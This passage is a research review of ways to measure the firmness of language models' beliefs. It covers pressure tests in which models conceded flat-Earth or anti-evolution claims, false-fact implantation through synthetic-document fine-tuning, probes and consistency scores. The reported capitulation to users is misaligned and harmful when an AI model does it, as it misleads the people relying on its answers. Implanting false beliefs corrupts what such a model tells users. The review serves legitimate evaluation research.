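All eight models tested in October 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave way, typically within three to eight turns, and relational pressure was enough. Among eight successors tested in February 2026, some of the flagship models rejected the relational challenges that had worked before, either pointing out the manipulation or refusing to continue. But Sokol and colleagues eventually made these models give way too, usually by getting them to concede that they could not validate their own reasoning and then arguing that the concession applied to the disputed fact. No model granted the argument while keeping the belief.

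The result shows that such paths exist, but not how often models take them, because one capitulation in five runs is enough to count. A model that gave way in 10 per cent of independent runs would do so at least once in five runs 41 per cent of the time. The number of turns isn't a uniform measure either, because the later challenges depended on what the model had said. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of when the conversation ended, either as soon as the model gave way or always after 20 turns.

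The findings about the newest models changed between versions of the paper. In the supplement to an earlier version, Sokol and colleagues reported that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted on all five topics. GPT-5.2 gave way in none of 65 turns, while the smaller GPT-5 mini gave way on every topic. The current version uses a longer sequence of challenges and reports capitulation paths for every model, so the earlier result shows resistance only to the particular script used then.

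The same supplement reports a test of whether resistance depends on the model's assigned personality. Sokol and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a system prompt that made it "friendly" and then disputed the Moon landings. After prolonged philosophical argument and personal attacks, the model answered that it had no justified degree of belief in the landings, but would say 50 per cent if it had to give a number. They infer that its usual firmness comes from instruction and rhetoric, since a person with a core belief would keep it even if their manner changed.

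This evidence is thin because it comes from one model and one topic. The persona may not have caused the result, since the current version reports that GPT-5.2 also gave way without it once the challenges went far enough. To isolate the persona's effect, an experimenter would have to run the same script many times with and without it. Still, the result is a good reason to treat the system prompt as part of the test conditions.

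The supplement also describes models that recovered. Gemini 3 Pro declared that evolution was false, but when the user pressed it to repeat this without caveats, it refused and retracted its earlier statement. It had received no new evidence about evolution in between. This is easier to explain if the model had been going along with the user than if it had lost the belief and then regained it.

This study tested the most recent models of any described here, but even its second group is from February 2026. Sokol and colleagues, who did not test Claude Opus 4.7, note that Anthropic has since described training it on synthetic data to make it less likely to give in to user pushback.

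### How deeply models believe implanted facts

An experimenter can't tell how firmly a model ought to hold a well-known fact. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, avoided this problem by implanting false facts and checking how far the model treated them like genuine knowledge. They gave 24 false facts to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, ranging from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, and compared three methods. The first states the fact persuasively in the system prompt. The second, AlphaEdit, alters selected weights. The third, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains the model further on about 40,000 documents, such as invented news articles and textbook passages, that treat the fact as true.

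Slocum and colleagues assess what they call belief depth in three ways:

- Generality: the model uses the fact in tasks that depend on it indirectly. If it believes that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, this should affect its estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget.
- Robustness: the model keeps the fact when told that its training included something false, when asked to criticise a text that contains the fact, and over four turns of debate with Claude Sonnet 4, which points out contradictions.
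- Internal representation: probes trained on ordinary true and false statements classify the implanted fact as true.

AlphaEdit did badly throughout. The prompted models did well on generality, and for most facts the probes also classified their false beliefs as true. But they often abandoned these beliefs in debate, whereas the models fine-tuned on synthetic documents usually kept them and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. Without the debate challenge, a researcher relying on indirect questions and standard probes would have rated prompting and fine-tuning as about equally effective.

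The model fine-tuned on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text. Slocum and colleagues also built a stricter probe by implanting both true and false facts in Llama 3.1 8B and looking for any direction in the activations that separated them. It detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all the events dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five dated shortly before. The researchers warn that the probe might be picking up quirks of the synthetic documents rather than disbelief.

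In tests with Qwen3 32B on six implanted facts, reasoning for up to 1,200 tokens did little to help the model recover the truth. The model rarely reversed a conclusion it had reached early on.

Sutradhar and Roger have since tried to train a single model to believe whatever fact appears inside a special tag in its prompt. On simple questions about new facts, Qwen3 8B acted on the fact without citing the prompt 9 per cent of the time before training and 86 per cent after training on 10,000 other facts. But under the two rebuttals, it kept new facts less often than models that had each been trained on the fact in question.

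They also used a Jacobian lens, a method that translates a model's activations into the words they would tend to produce, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". In the trained model, these words appeared no more often for the false facts in the tag than for true ones. A model may thus show no internal sign of disbelieving a fact and still give it up after two rebuttals. Either the model believed the fact weakly or the lens missed signs of disbelief, and the challenge test alone can't tell us which.

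Slocum's models date from 2024 and 2025. Sutradhar and Roger found similar trends in two other small models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, but their largest model has 27 billion parameters. They expect beliefs to become harder to implant as models grow more capable.

### What resistance measures besides entrenchment

A user's flat denial tests whether the model accepts new information, which AGM revision assumes it will. Credibility-limited revision allows an agent to reject new information because of a firmly held belief, but even there, acceptance also depends on how much the model trusts the source, how good the argument is, and how much the model generally defers to users.

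The challenges used by Sokol and colleagues come closer to measuring entrenchment. The user first gets the model to accept another claim, such as that it cannot verify its training data, and then argues that this claim conflicts with its belief about the Earth. If the model treats the two as incompatible, it has to choose between them, much as in a retraction query. The researchers predict that a system with core beliefs would keep the belief and reconsider the concession. But the two claims are compatible. A model can be right to believe sources it cannot check, so giving up the belief may reflect a bad inference instead of low entrenchment. The concession also varies between conversations, so different beliefs are not tested against the same claim.

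There is still a good case for using resistance as the behavioural measure of firmness. According to the work in psychology and philosophy that Sokol and colleagues draw on, people protect their most central beliefs even when they cannot answer an objection. An agent that drops a belief whenever someone questions it hardly seems to hold it firmly. The experiments by Slocum and colleagues support this, since only pressure revealed how shallow the prompted beliefs were. For someone who relies on a model's answers, it also matters more whether those answers survive an argument than how they are ranked.

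A model may change its answer when challenged for reasons other than a weak belief, such as politeness. In one exchange, GPT-5.2 offered to accept a flat Earth as a premise for the conversation but refused to affirm it as a fact. A model that changes its answer might also be accepting a premise only for the conversation, without saying so, and Sokol and colleagues concede that their coding cannot rule this out. Changing an answer may also be the right response to evidence. A model with a confidence of 0.6 ought to switch if a source that is right 95 per cent of the time contradicts it.

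Sokol and colleagues can answer the point about evidence, because their challenges gave no evidence about the Earth or the Moon landings, and a stranger's word should hardly change anyone's mind about whether 2 + 2 = 4. This doesn't address the point about politeness.

High resistance can also mislead. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models on conversations in which they had given way, and GPT-4o-mini afterwards resisted 98.6 per cent of the time. Mistral 7B rose from 36 to 79 per cent, while the Llama models stayed below 14. Such training might make beliefs firmer, or it might teach the model to repeat whatever it said first. Sokol and colleagues argue that it doesn't matter where the resistance comes from, as long as it extends to kinds of pressure absent from training. This test is sensible, but a model that never changed any answer would also pass it. Resistance is a good measure of whether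 an answer will last in a conversation, but it measures entrenchment poorly unless the experimenter controls for the other causes of resistance.

### Controls

| Control | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|
| Ask again without any challenge | The effect of the challenge from sampling noise and small changes in the prompt |
| Hide the first answer, or attribute it to another model | Firmness from the tendency to repeat an earlier answer |
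| Vary the stated reliability of the source, down to pure guessing | Response to evidence from deference |
| Make the same objection with and without an argument | The strength of the argument from the effect of being contradicted |
| Challenge wrong answers as well as right ones | Well-founded confidence from general stubbornness |
| After the change, set a task that depends on the fact without mentioning it | A changed belief from a polite concession |
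| Repeat the script under several system prompts | Firmness of the belief from the assigned persona |

None of the studies uses all seven. Kumaran and colleagues come closest on the first three, and Qu and colleagues challenge both right and wrong answers. An experimenter could check whether a model yielded only out of politeness by then giving it the indirect tasks of Slocum and colleagues. The tasks must be given in the same conversation or a copy of it. In a fresh context the model would return to its first answer even if it had sincerely accepted the correction, because a conversation does not alter its weights. The check is imperfect, since a model can keep up a pretence through several tasks. In one transcript, GPT-4o accepted a flat Earth and went on to explain how day and night would work there.

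An invented example shows how the controls change the interpretation. Suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions correctly.

| Condition | Answers changed out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Asked again without a challenge | 4 |
| Told that a source which is right 50 per cent of the time disagrees | 29 |
| Told that a source which is right 95 per cent of the time disagrees | 33 |

The model changed nearly as many answers for a source that was only guessing as it did for a reliable one, so most of the changes were not a response to evidence. An experimenter who had only the last row would conclude instead that about a third of the beliefs were weak, or that the model was sensibly following a reliable source. Suppose the experimenter then gives the model, for each of the 33 facts, a calculation that depends on that fact, and in 26 cases the model still uses its original answer. The model may have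 given up the other 7 beliefs. But it also changed 4 answers without any challenge, so some of those 7 changes could be noise, and the experimenter should repeat the test on them before calling any of the beliefs weak.

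## Measuring how well a belief holds up beside the model's other beliefs

In a challenge test, the experimenter writes objections to a belief and presents them to the model. An experimenter can also test a belief against the model's other beliefs. The experimenter takes a statement that the model accepts or leaves open, supposes that it is true, and checks whether the belief is still probable. No user disagrees with the model in this test, so politeness and trust can't affect the result.

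### Leitgeb's stability theory

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb developed this idea to connect belief with probability. A probability threshold alone does not give a belief set, because two claims can each pass the threshold while their conjunction falls below it. Leitgeb therefore also requires a belief's probability to stay high when the agent supposes other things to be true.

The definition in Leitgeb's *A Joint Theory of Belief and Probability* treats a proposition X as a set of possible worlds. X is stable at threshold r if:

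P(X given Y) > r for every Y that is compatible with X and has a probability above 0

The Y that gives X its lowest probability consists of the least probable world in X and all the worlds outside X. Abe's four worlds had probabilities of 0.87 (both true), 0.08 (only p), 0.04 (only q) and 0.01 (neither). For both p and q, this Y contains every world except the first, so it is the same news as in a retraction query, that p and q are not both true. Given that news, p has a probability of 0.62 and q of 0.31, as before, so with r at one half, p is stable but q is not. The conjunction p ∧ q is also stable because its probability never falls below 0.87, as is p ∨ q, whose probability never falls below 0.80.

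In Leitgeb's theory, an agent believes one stable proposition and everything that follows from it. If Abe's stable proposition is p ∧ q, he also believes p and q, and all his beliefs have a probability of at least 0.87. His beliefs form a belief set, which a probability threshold alone could not guarantee. He can believe q although it is not stable alone, because only suppositions he does not disbelieve can count against his beliefs. He disbelieves that at least one of p and q is false, and under the remaining suppositions the probability of q never falls below 0.9.

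When r is at least one half, the stable propositions nest inside one another. If two stable propositions each contained a world that the other lacked, each of these worlds would have to be more probable than the other, which is impossible. Abe's stable propositions, from smallest to largest, are p ∧ q, p and p ∨ q. Ranking the worlds in the smallest one first, then the worlds that each larger one adds, and then the remaining worlds gives the same order as the ranks 0, 1, 2 and 3 that generated his entrenchment ordering. For an ideal agent, stable probability and entrenchment are therefore closely related.

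The usual complaint is that stability is too demanding. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets, "ticket 1 will lose" has a probability of 0.99, but this falls to 0.5 if we suppose that ticket 1 or ticket 2 wins. When r is one half, the agent can believe only what is already certain about the draw. In *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States*, Rott (2017) argues that the theory may be too sceptical for real life. Rott calculated how likely a random probability distribution is to produce an informative belief set, and a rival theory by Lin and Kelly did much better by this measure, as Douven and Rott explain in later work.

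### A graded version for language models

In Leitgeb's theory, one damaging supposition makes a belief unstable, just as a thousand would. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, count the suppositions instead. Their measure, γ (gamma), takes every other statement x that the model accepts or leaves open and finds the share under which p stays above a threshold t:

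γ(p) = (number of x with P(p given x) > t) / (number of x)

They estimate the probabilities from the model's activations, using Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's three-class probe. The probe is trained on true statements, such as "The city of Surat is located in India", false statements, and statements about invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", on which a model should have no opinion. For each class, a separate classifier scores every token and keeps the highest score. A further step, fitted on other statements, converts the three scores into probabilities of True, False and Neither that add up to one. The most probable class determines whether the model believes the statement, disbelieves it or is undecided, so a false statement can count as a belief.

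Dies and colleagues set the threshold t separately for each model and subject, as the lowest True probability among the statements that the probe classed as beliefs. The probe chooses among three classes, so the most probable one must have at least a third of the probability, and t can fall to about 0.33.

To estimate P(p given x), they join the two statements into one sentence, "Given x, p", and train a second probe on such sentences. The training labels follow a truth table for conditionals by Cooper and Cantwell. If x is labeled True or Neither, the sentence gets the same label as p. If x is labeled False, the sentence is labeled Neither, whatever p's label is. The estimate is the probability this second probe gives that the sentence is True.

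The numbers in this example are invented, but the cities come from Dies and colleagues' explanation of the idea. A model accepts the first four statements in the table, with True probabilities of 0.93, 0.93, 0.88 and 0.52, and is undecided on the last two. The threshold is 0.52, the lowest of the four. Each belief is tested against the other five statements.

| x | "Given x, Paris is in France" | "Given x, Oslo is in Norway" |
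|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | – | 0.90 |
| Oslo is in Norway | 0.91 | – |
| Surat is in India | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Palembang is in Indonesia | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Norminsk is in Jamoates | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Oslo is in Sweden | 0.90 | 0.21 |

The belief about Paris stays above 0.52 in all five cases, so its stability is 1. The belief about Oslo does so in three, so its stability is 0.6. The model is equally confident of both, but it has not ruled out a competing belief about Oslo.

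### Results from twelve models

Dies and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models date from 2024 or early 2025, so none is a current flagship. The statements covered the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words. In each subject, a model had 600 to 700 beliefs, which the researchers tested against 1,000 to 1,600 accepted or undecided statements.

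| | Cities | Medicines | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average stability (median model) | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Variation in stability that confidence explains (median R²) | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Correlation between models in the unexplained part (median) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Adjustment needed for coherence (median) | 0.015 | 0.052 | 0.062 |
| Models whose less stable beliefs moved more under challenge | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
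| Of these, clearly so (95% interval wholly above zero) | 4 | 4 | 3 |

For the second row, they fitted a smooth curve that predicts a belief's stability from its confidence, and tested it on beliefs they had held back. In the median model, the curve explained less than half of the variation in stability in every subject. This shows that stability is not just confidence on another scale. It doesn't show that the unexplained variation is a real property of the beliefs, because noise and errors in the probe's confidence measurements would also reduce the share explained.

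The third row is evidence against pure noise. A belief that was less stable than its confidence predicted in one model tended to be so in others, and 99 per cent of the correlations between models were positive. However, all the models received the same statements in the same words. A rare name or an awkward sentence could disturb the probe in every model, and Dies and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't rule this out. The correlations are also modest. With a correlation of 0.3, one model's ranking accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in another's.

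Coherence here means that a single joint distribution could produce the probabilities measured for p, for x and for "Given x, p". This requires four inequalities to hold. For instance, "Given x, p" can't have a higher False probability than p has alone. At most 0.21 per cent of pairs satisfied all four inequalities in any model and subject. Small errors are enough to fail this test. If p has a False probability of 0.01, a reading of 0.02 for "Given x, p" breaks the rule. The sizes of the errors are therefore more informative. In the median model, each probability typically had to change by 1.5 percentage points for cities and about 6 for words to reach the nearest coherent set. Even small adjustments could push many estimates across the threshold, though, so Dies and colleagues do not claim that the stability scores would hold after them. They also checked pairs one at a time, which cannot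 establish that all of a model's probabilities fit together.

The last two rows come from a challenge test. Dies and colleagues paired beliefs that had almost identical confidence but different stability. They asked the model whether each belief was true, then objected three times without giving a reason, for example with "I'm not convinced. Can you think it over one more time?" At each step, they recorded how far the probability of the original answer moved in either direction. The average movement was larger for the less stable beliefs in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject.

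The differences were small, with a median between 0.01 and 0.03 in probability per step. Of the 36 confidence intervals, 11 were wholly positive, 24 included zero, and one, for Llama 3.2 3B on cities, was wholly negative. If stability made no difference, about one interval in 36 would be wholly positive by chance, so 11 is good evidence that the effect exists in some models. But none of the 11 came from a Llama model or from either of the two models with more than 27 billion parameters, so the results give little reason to expect the effect in much larger systems. The movement also includes cases where the model became more sure of its answer, so a large movement doesn't necessarily mean that the belief weakened.

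### What the scores depend on

Dies and colleagues obtained thresholds from 0.357 to 0.557, and those for words were below one half in all 12 models. When the threshold is below one half, a belief can count as surviving even if the second probe assigns "Given x, p" a higher probability of being False or Neither, taken together, than of being True. The proof that stable propositions nest also fails in that case, so the link to Leitgeb's theory is weaker.

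Because the threshold is a minimum, one borderline statement sets it for all the others. If the statement about Palembang in the example had only just counted as a belief, with a True probability of 0.40, the threshold would fall to 0.40. The belief about Oslo would survive the supposition about Norminsk, and its stability would rise from 0.6 to 0.8, even though the model's probabilities for the Oslo statement would be the same. Scores from models with different thresholds are therefore hard to compare.

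The score also weights every x equally. In the example, "Oslo is in Sweden" is one statement in five, but in the experiment it would be one in about 1,200 and would change the score by less than 0.001. The collection has only about four statements for each real city, so most of the suppositions are irrelevant to the belief being tested. Learning that Surat is in India should not change anyone's view of where Oslo is. If an irrelevant statement lowers the estimate, it has disturbed either the model's representation of p or the probe's reading of it, and neither is the kind of conflict shown in the Oslo example.

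When x is true or undecided, the training label for "Given x, p" is the label of p alone, so the probe never learns that one statement can be evidence for or against another. If both probes classified every statement correctly and with certainty, every belief would have a stability of 1. Lower scores therefore come from uncertainty and from the effects of putting one statement before another.

The estimate is also a joint probability rather than a conditional one, because the truth table makes "Given x, p" true when p is true and x is not false. A conditional probability would require dividing by the probability that x is not false, which this estimator does not do. If a belief has a True probability of 0.93 and an unrelated, undecided x has a 40 per cent chance of being false, the conditional probability of p is still 0.93, but the joint probability is 0.93 × 0.60, or 0.56. For a belief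 at 0.85, the joint probability is 0.51, which would fail the threshold in the example. Doubtful statements therefore push less confident beliefs below the threshold first, so the method itself produces some of the relation between stability and confidence.

Dies and colleagues say that the estimate is not a standard conditional probability and that they want a shift from True towards Neither to count against a belief. They built a second estimator that does the division a conditional probability requires, using sentences of the form "x and p". The two estimators ranked beliefs similarly, with median correlations of 0.71 to 0.81. But under the second, most scores were close to 1, the differences between subjects shrank, and the correlation between models in the unexplained part fell to 0.05 for cities. Less stable beliefs moved more in 26 of 36 settings, compared with 30 under the first estimator.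 Reversing the order to "p and x" also changed the scores. Of two alternative probes, one broadly reproduced the main results and the other did so less consistently.

The measure uses the same list of statements for every belief in a given model and subject, so a doubtful x can't by itself explain why one belief is less stable than another held with equal confidence. The difference must come from something about the belief or the sentence that expresses it, and in some models it predicts behaviour. Readers can therefore put some trust in the rankings that Dies and colleagues report within one model and subject, but the absolute values, such as 0.88 for cities, only have meaning relative to one probe and one estimator.

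### How stability differs from entrenchment

In the AGM model, an agent that learns something compatible with its beliefs adds it and gives nothing up. An ideal AGM agent would therefore keep all its beliefs after learning any x that it accepts or leaves open, and each belief would have a stability of 1. The entrenchment ordering only matters when the agent learns something it disbelieves, and the definition of graded stability excludes such statements.

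For example, Abe and Bob both disbelieve that the party will withhold its support, so the statements x never include this. Given any statement they do include, each man's probability for Ms Smith's vote stays above 0.9. At any threshold up to 0.9, the belief therefore has a stability of 1 for both men, although only one of them would keep it if he learned that the party would withhold its support.

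Graded stability also treats conjunctions differently from entrenchment. Suppose half of the statements x lower p below the threshold and the other half lower q below it. Then p and q each have a stability of 0.5, but p ∧ q falls below the threshold under every x, so its stability is 0. Conjunctiveness would require p ∧ q to be as stable as the less stable of p and q. Dominance holds for graded stability when the probabilities are coherent, because a consequence of p is at least as probable as p under any supposition. γ(p) also depends on which statements the experimenter put on the list, whereas adding statements to the list does not change how an entrenchment ordering ranks p and q.

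In both, the firmness of a belief depends on its relation to other beliefs, so two beliefs held with equal confidence can differ in firmness. The two would be closer if x could be "p and q are not both true", since the method would then be a retraction query that reads activations instead of answers. The present estimator can't handle this x, because a model that believes both p and q disbelieves it, and the second probe has learned to class any sentence that begins with a false condition as Neither.

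### Consistency across related questions

Another way to avoid irrelevant statements is to choose only related ones. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gathered 2,000 facts that do not change with time, each with about eight "neighbour" facts, such as prerequisites, implications and related topics. They asked the model each question repeatedly and computed a score called Neighbor-Consistency Belief, which is the share of correct answers to the main question multiplied by the geometric mean of the shares for its neighbours. If a model always gets the main question right and gets four neighbours right in 100, 100, 80 and 50 per cent of its answers, the geometric mean is the fourth root of 0.4, and the score is about 0.80.

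The method needs only the model's answers, so it also works on models whose activations are not public. Xu and colleagues used it to show that a model can answer a question consistently and still be easily misled. Qwen3 30B answered 995 questions correctly in all 30 attempts, but its accuracy on them fell to 33.8 per cent after it was given misleading context. One question was which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. The model always answered Marcelo Viana, but changed its answer when other agents in the prompt agreed on Jacob Palis.

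The main tests used facts on which a model's answers had been perfectly consistent, and compared the highest-scoring 35 per cent with the lowest-scoring 35 per cent. The pressure came either from simulated peers or from sources of varying authority. The table shows how far accuracy fell after one piece of interference.

| Model | Peers: high score | Peers: low score | Sources: high score | Sources: low score |
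|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 16.0% | 25.7% | 12.8% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 17.6% | 28.8% | 14.6% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 11.3% | 22.6% | 12.3% | 22.1% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7% | 28.3% | 11.8% | 19.3% |

The gap is similar in all four models, and it is larger and more regular than the effect of graded stability in Dies and colleagues' challenge test, though the two experiments measured different things. The gap does not prove that the neighbours matter beyond confidence, because a model may be more confident of some facts in the perfect group than of others. A model that would answer a question correctly 95 per cent of the time still has a 21 per cent chance of getting 30 out of 30. Using token probabilities for the main answer would control for confidence more strictly.

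The score also measures knowledge as much as belief. An answer only counts if it is correct, so a false belief scores zero however firmly the model holds it and however well it fits with the model's other errors. A true belief also scores zero if the model never gets one of its neighbours right. Xu and colleagues note that models tend to do badly on obscure subjects, and that nobody has checked the score against human judgements of understanding.

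Asking Qwen3 30B to reconsider its answers reduced the fall in accuracy under peer pressure from 28.8 to 16.0 per cent for low-scoring facts. The model recovered many of its correct answers without new evidence, which suggests that it had temporarily deferred to its peers rather than changed its belief. High-scoring facts still did better after reconsideration, with a fall of 9.6 per cent.

### What a model believes while it is answering

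Xu and colleagues work entirely from answers, and Dies and colleagues mostly from activations. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* gives a reason to use activations when predicting which answers a model will take back. Its experiments used wrong answers that the model could identify as wrong. For example, a model names Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, but gives a different birthplace when asked separately where she was born. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters rarely took such answers back, and OLMo 2 7B did so for fewer than 2 per cent of its wrong answers about celebrities' children.

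The probe that predicted these retractions was trained on general-knowledge questions, with no examples of retraction. The model's uncertainty was a much weaker predictor. A probe score for a single answer is also a form of confidence, since it concerns one statement taken alone. The result therefore compares two ways of measuring confidence, and the one based on activations predicted retractions better. This supports Dies and colleagues' choice of a probe, but it does not show that stability is a better measure than confidence or that relations between beliefs add anything.

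The experimenters also altered the activations at the last token of the answer. Shifting them in the probe's "false" direction made the models retract more than 70 per cent of all their answers, including correct ones, and shifting them the other way reduced retraction almost to zero. So the direction the probe reads influences behaviour. Part of the effect is indirect, because the "false" shift also made the models continue writing after the answer, often adding facts, such as a birthplace, that they could use to detect the error.

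For most of these wrong answers, the probe indicated that the model believed what it had just written, even though it said otherwise in a fresh context. So a belief can change within a single reply, before any user has objected. Dies and colleagues present each statement by itself, so their scores describe what the model believes before it has given an answer. To find out whether a model will stand by an answer, an experimenter has to probe the model right after it answers.

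## Testing whether the answers fit a single ordering

Sorting and Bradley–Terry fits return a ranking even for random answers, so the experimenter has to test each entrenchment postulate separately. Each test needs suitable statements, a criterion for passing, and the score that random answers would get. The last column of the table gives this score for a model that chooses which of two statements to keep at random, with equal probability.

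| Postulate | Statements to compare | The model passes if | Random pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | Three beliefs, in all three pairs | The choices do not form a cycle | 75% |
| Dominance, direct | p and a consequence q | It does not keep p and give up q | 50% |
| Dominance, indirect | p, q and an unrelated r that p outlasts | q outlasts r too | 50% |
| Conjunctiveness | p, q and an r that both outlast | "p and q" outlasts r | 50% |
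| Minimality | A belief and an undecided statement | It keeps the belief | 50% |
| Maximality | A belief and a logical truth | It keeps the logical truth | 50% |

These rates change if the model can also drop both statements. If it picks each of the three outcomes equally often, 13 of the 27 possible results for a triple fit an ordering with ties, so it passes transitivity 48 per cent of the time. It passes direct dominance 67 per cent of the time, because dominance allows a tie. It passes each of the other four tests 33 per cent of the time.

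A literature search found no study that ran this set of tests on a language model's beliefs, but researchers have run some of the tests on models' preferences and rankings of people and texts.

### Cyclic triples

If a model keeps p over q, q over r, and r over p, the triple is cyclic and no ordering fits the model's choices. Ten statements give 45 pairs and 120 triples, of which at most 40 can be cyclic. The three comparisons in a triple can come out in eight ways, two of them cyclic, so random choices produce 30 cyclic triples on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.7.

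Nobody has to inspect the triples one by one. If there are n statements and statement i outlasts w(i) of the others, the number of cyclic triples is:

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ w(i)(w(i) − 1)/2

The first term counts all the triples. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one statement outlasts the other two, so the sum counts the triples without a cycle. Kendall's coefficient of consistence, ζ (zeta), compares T with its maximum:

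ζ = 1 − T / T(max)

For n statements, T(max) is n(n² − 4)/24 when n is even and n(n² − 1)/24 when n is odd. A coefficient of 1 means there are no cycles. Random choices give an average coefficient of 0.25 with ten statements and 0.5 with four, so a coefficient of 0.5 is hard to interpret without knowing how many statements were compared.

The coefficient ζ depends on the number of cycles, and a single mistaken choice can create many cycles or none. Suppose a model's choices fit a perfect ordering of ten statements, except that it gives up the most entrenched statement to keep the least entrenched. That choice forms a cycle with each of the other eight statements, and ζ falls to 0.8. Reversing the choice between two neighbours in the ordering would create no cycles. So it helps to also report the smallest number of choices that must be reversed to remove every cycle. *Diagnosing LLM Judge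 Reliability* (2026) uses this idea in one of its methods for ranking texts from a model's pairwise choices.

Some researchers instead check whether a whole group of statements is free of cycles. *Aligning with Logic* (2024) scores transitivity over random subsets of a fixed size and notes that the score usually falls as the subsets grow. The same happens with random choices, which avoid cycles in 75 per cent of triples, 38 per cent of groups of four and 12 per cent of groups of five. Allowing ties makes more inconsistencies possible. Without ties, at most two of the four triples among four statements can be cyclic, but *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) shows that all four can be inconsistent when ties are allowed.

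For long lists, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues show in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) that a random sample of pairs gives an unbiased estimate of ζ if one uses only the triples whose three pairs were all sampled. With 50 statements and 40 per cent of the pairs, an experimenter asks about 490 pairs instead of 1,225 and has roughly 1,250 complete triples.

They also show that answers with few cycles can still give an unreliable ranking. A model that made up a new random order in each run, and followed it in every answer, would have a ζ of 1 every time but no stable ranking. They asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters which of two people should come first for housing or for emergency treatment. Llama 3 8B had the highest ζ in all four datasets. Qwen2.5 7B had the lowest ζ in three of them, but its rankings agreed best between runs in all four. Experimenters should therefore report the agreement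 between runs alongside ζ. Kendall's τ (tau) measures this agreement. It is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

### When the answers vary between runs

If a model keeps p over q in 14 runs out of 20, its choices are not simply "p over q", and transitivity has to apply to the shares. Let P(p, q) be the share of runs in which the model keeps p over q, counting a tie as half. Suppose P(p, q) and P(q, r) are both at least one half. Two conditions are then in common use:

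- Weak stochastic transitivity requires P(p, r) to be at least one half.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires P(p, r) to be at least as large as the larger of P(p, q) and P(q, r).

If the shares vary at random around one half, about 75 per cent of triples satisfy the weak condition and 25 per cent satisfy the strong condition.

An ordering of majority choices needs only the weak condition, but Bradley–Terry scores need the strong one because the gaps between them add up. Suppose a model keeps p over q in 88 per cent of runs, q over r in 88 per cent, and p over r in only 73 per cent. In log odds, these leads are about 2, 2 and 1, but a Bradley–Terry model would require the third to be the sum of the first two, which is 4. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) splits such results into a linear part and a cyclic part. In this example, the linear part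 gives leads of 1, 1 and 2. The cyclic part adds 1 to the leads of p over q, q over r, and r over p, which reduces the lead of p over r from 2 to 1. The order p, q, r is still correct, but the Bradley–Terry scores misrepresent how reliably the model makes each choice.

Small samples often break the strong condition by chance. In the invented example with four statements, copper outlasted Waterloo in 16 runs and the Danube in 15, while Waterloo outlasted the Danube slightly more often than the reverse. The strong condition therefore required copper to outlast the Danube in at least 16 runs, one more than it did.

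### Statements and their consequences

To test dominance, the experimenter needs a statement p that entails q without q entailing p. One way to get such pairs is to make a statement progressively vaguer, for example by saying that the Battle of Waterloo took place on 18 June 1815, then in June 1815, then in 1815, then between 1810 and 1820. Each statement entails the ones after it.

Setting p directly against q is a weak test. Since p implies q, saying that they are not both true amounts to saying that p is false. The model can pass just by inferring that 18 June 1815 is in 1815, whether or not it has an entrenchment ordering. The indirect test is harder because it compares p and q with a third statement in separate questions, and neither question refers to the other. If the model keeps "on 18 June 1815" over a statement about the Danube, it must also keep "in 1815" over that statement.

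Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran a similar test on models' preferences. They built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome in increasing order of desirability, such as a person feeling, for ten minutes, faintly content, happy, or happier than ever before. The models chose between each version and each of 30 fixed alternatives 20 times, with each option coming first in half of the trials. A model passed if its rate of choosing the ladder outcome never fell from one version to the next more desirable one.

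*Incoherent Values?*, the MINT laboratory's web summary of its study, reports that models ordered two versions from the same ladder correctly 97.3 per cent of the time on average. When models compared the versions with the fixed alternatives, only 59.5 per cent of the seven-step sequences passed. Scores ranged from 10 per cent for GLM-4.5 Base, which has only been pre-trained, to 80 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.4's score from 41 to 59 per cent.

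The criterion is strict, since one small dip fails the whole sequence, and seven different rates in random order would have a 1 in 5,040 chance of passing. It can also be too lenient, because a model that never chose the ladder outcome would produce a flat line and pass. None of the models is a current flagship, and the experiment tested preferences, such as happiness over alligators, rather than beliefs. Still, the models that ordered the steps almost perfectly in direct comparisons often failed in indirect ones, so testing dominance only directly could badly overestimate a model's consistency.

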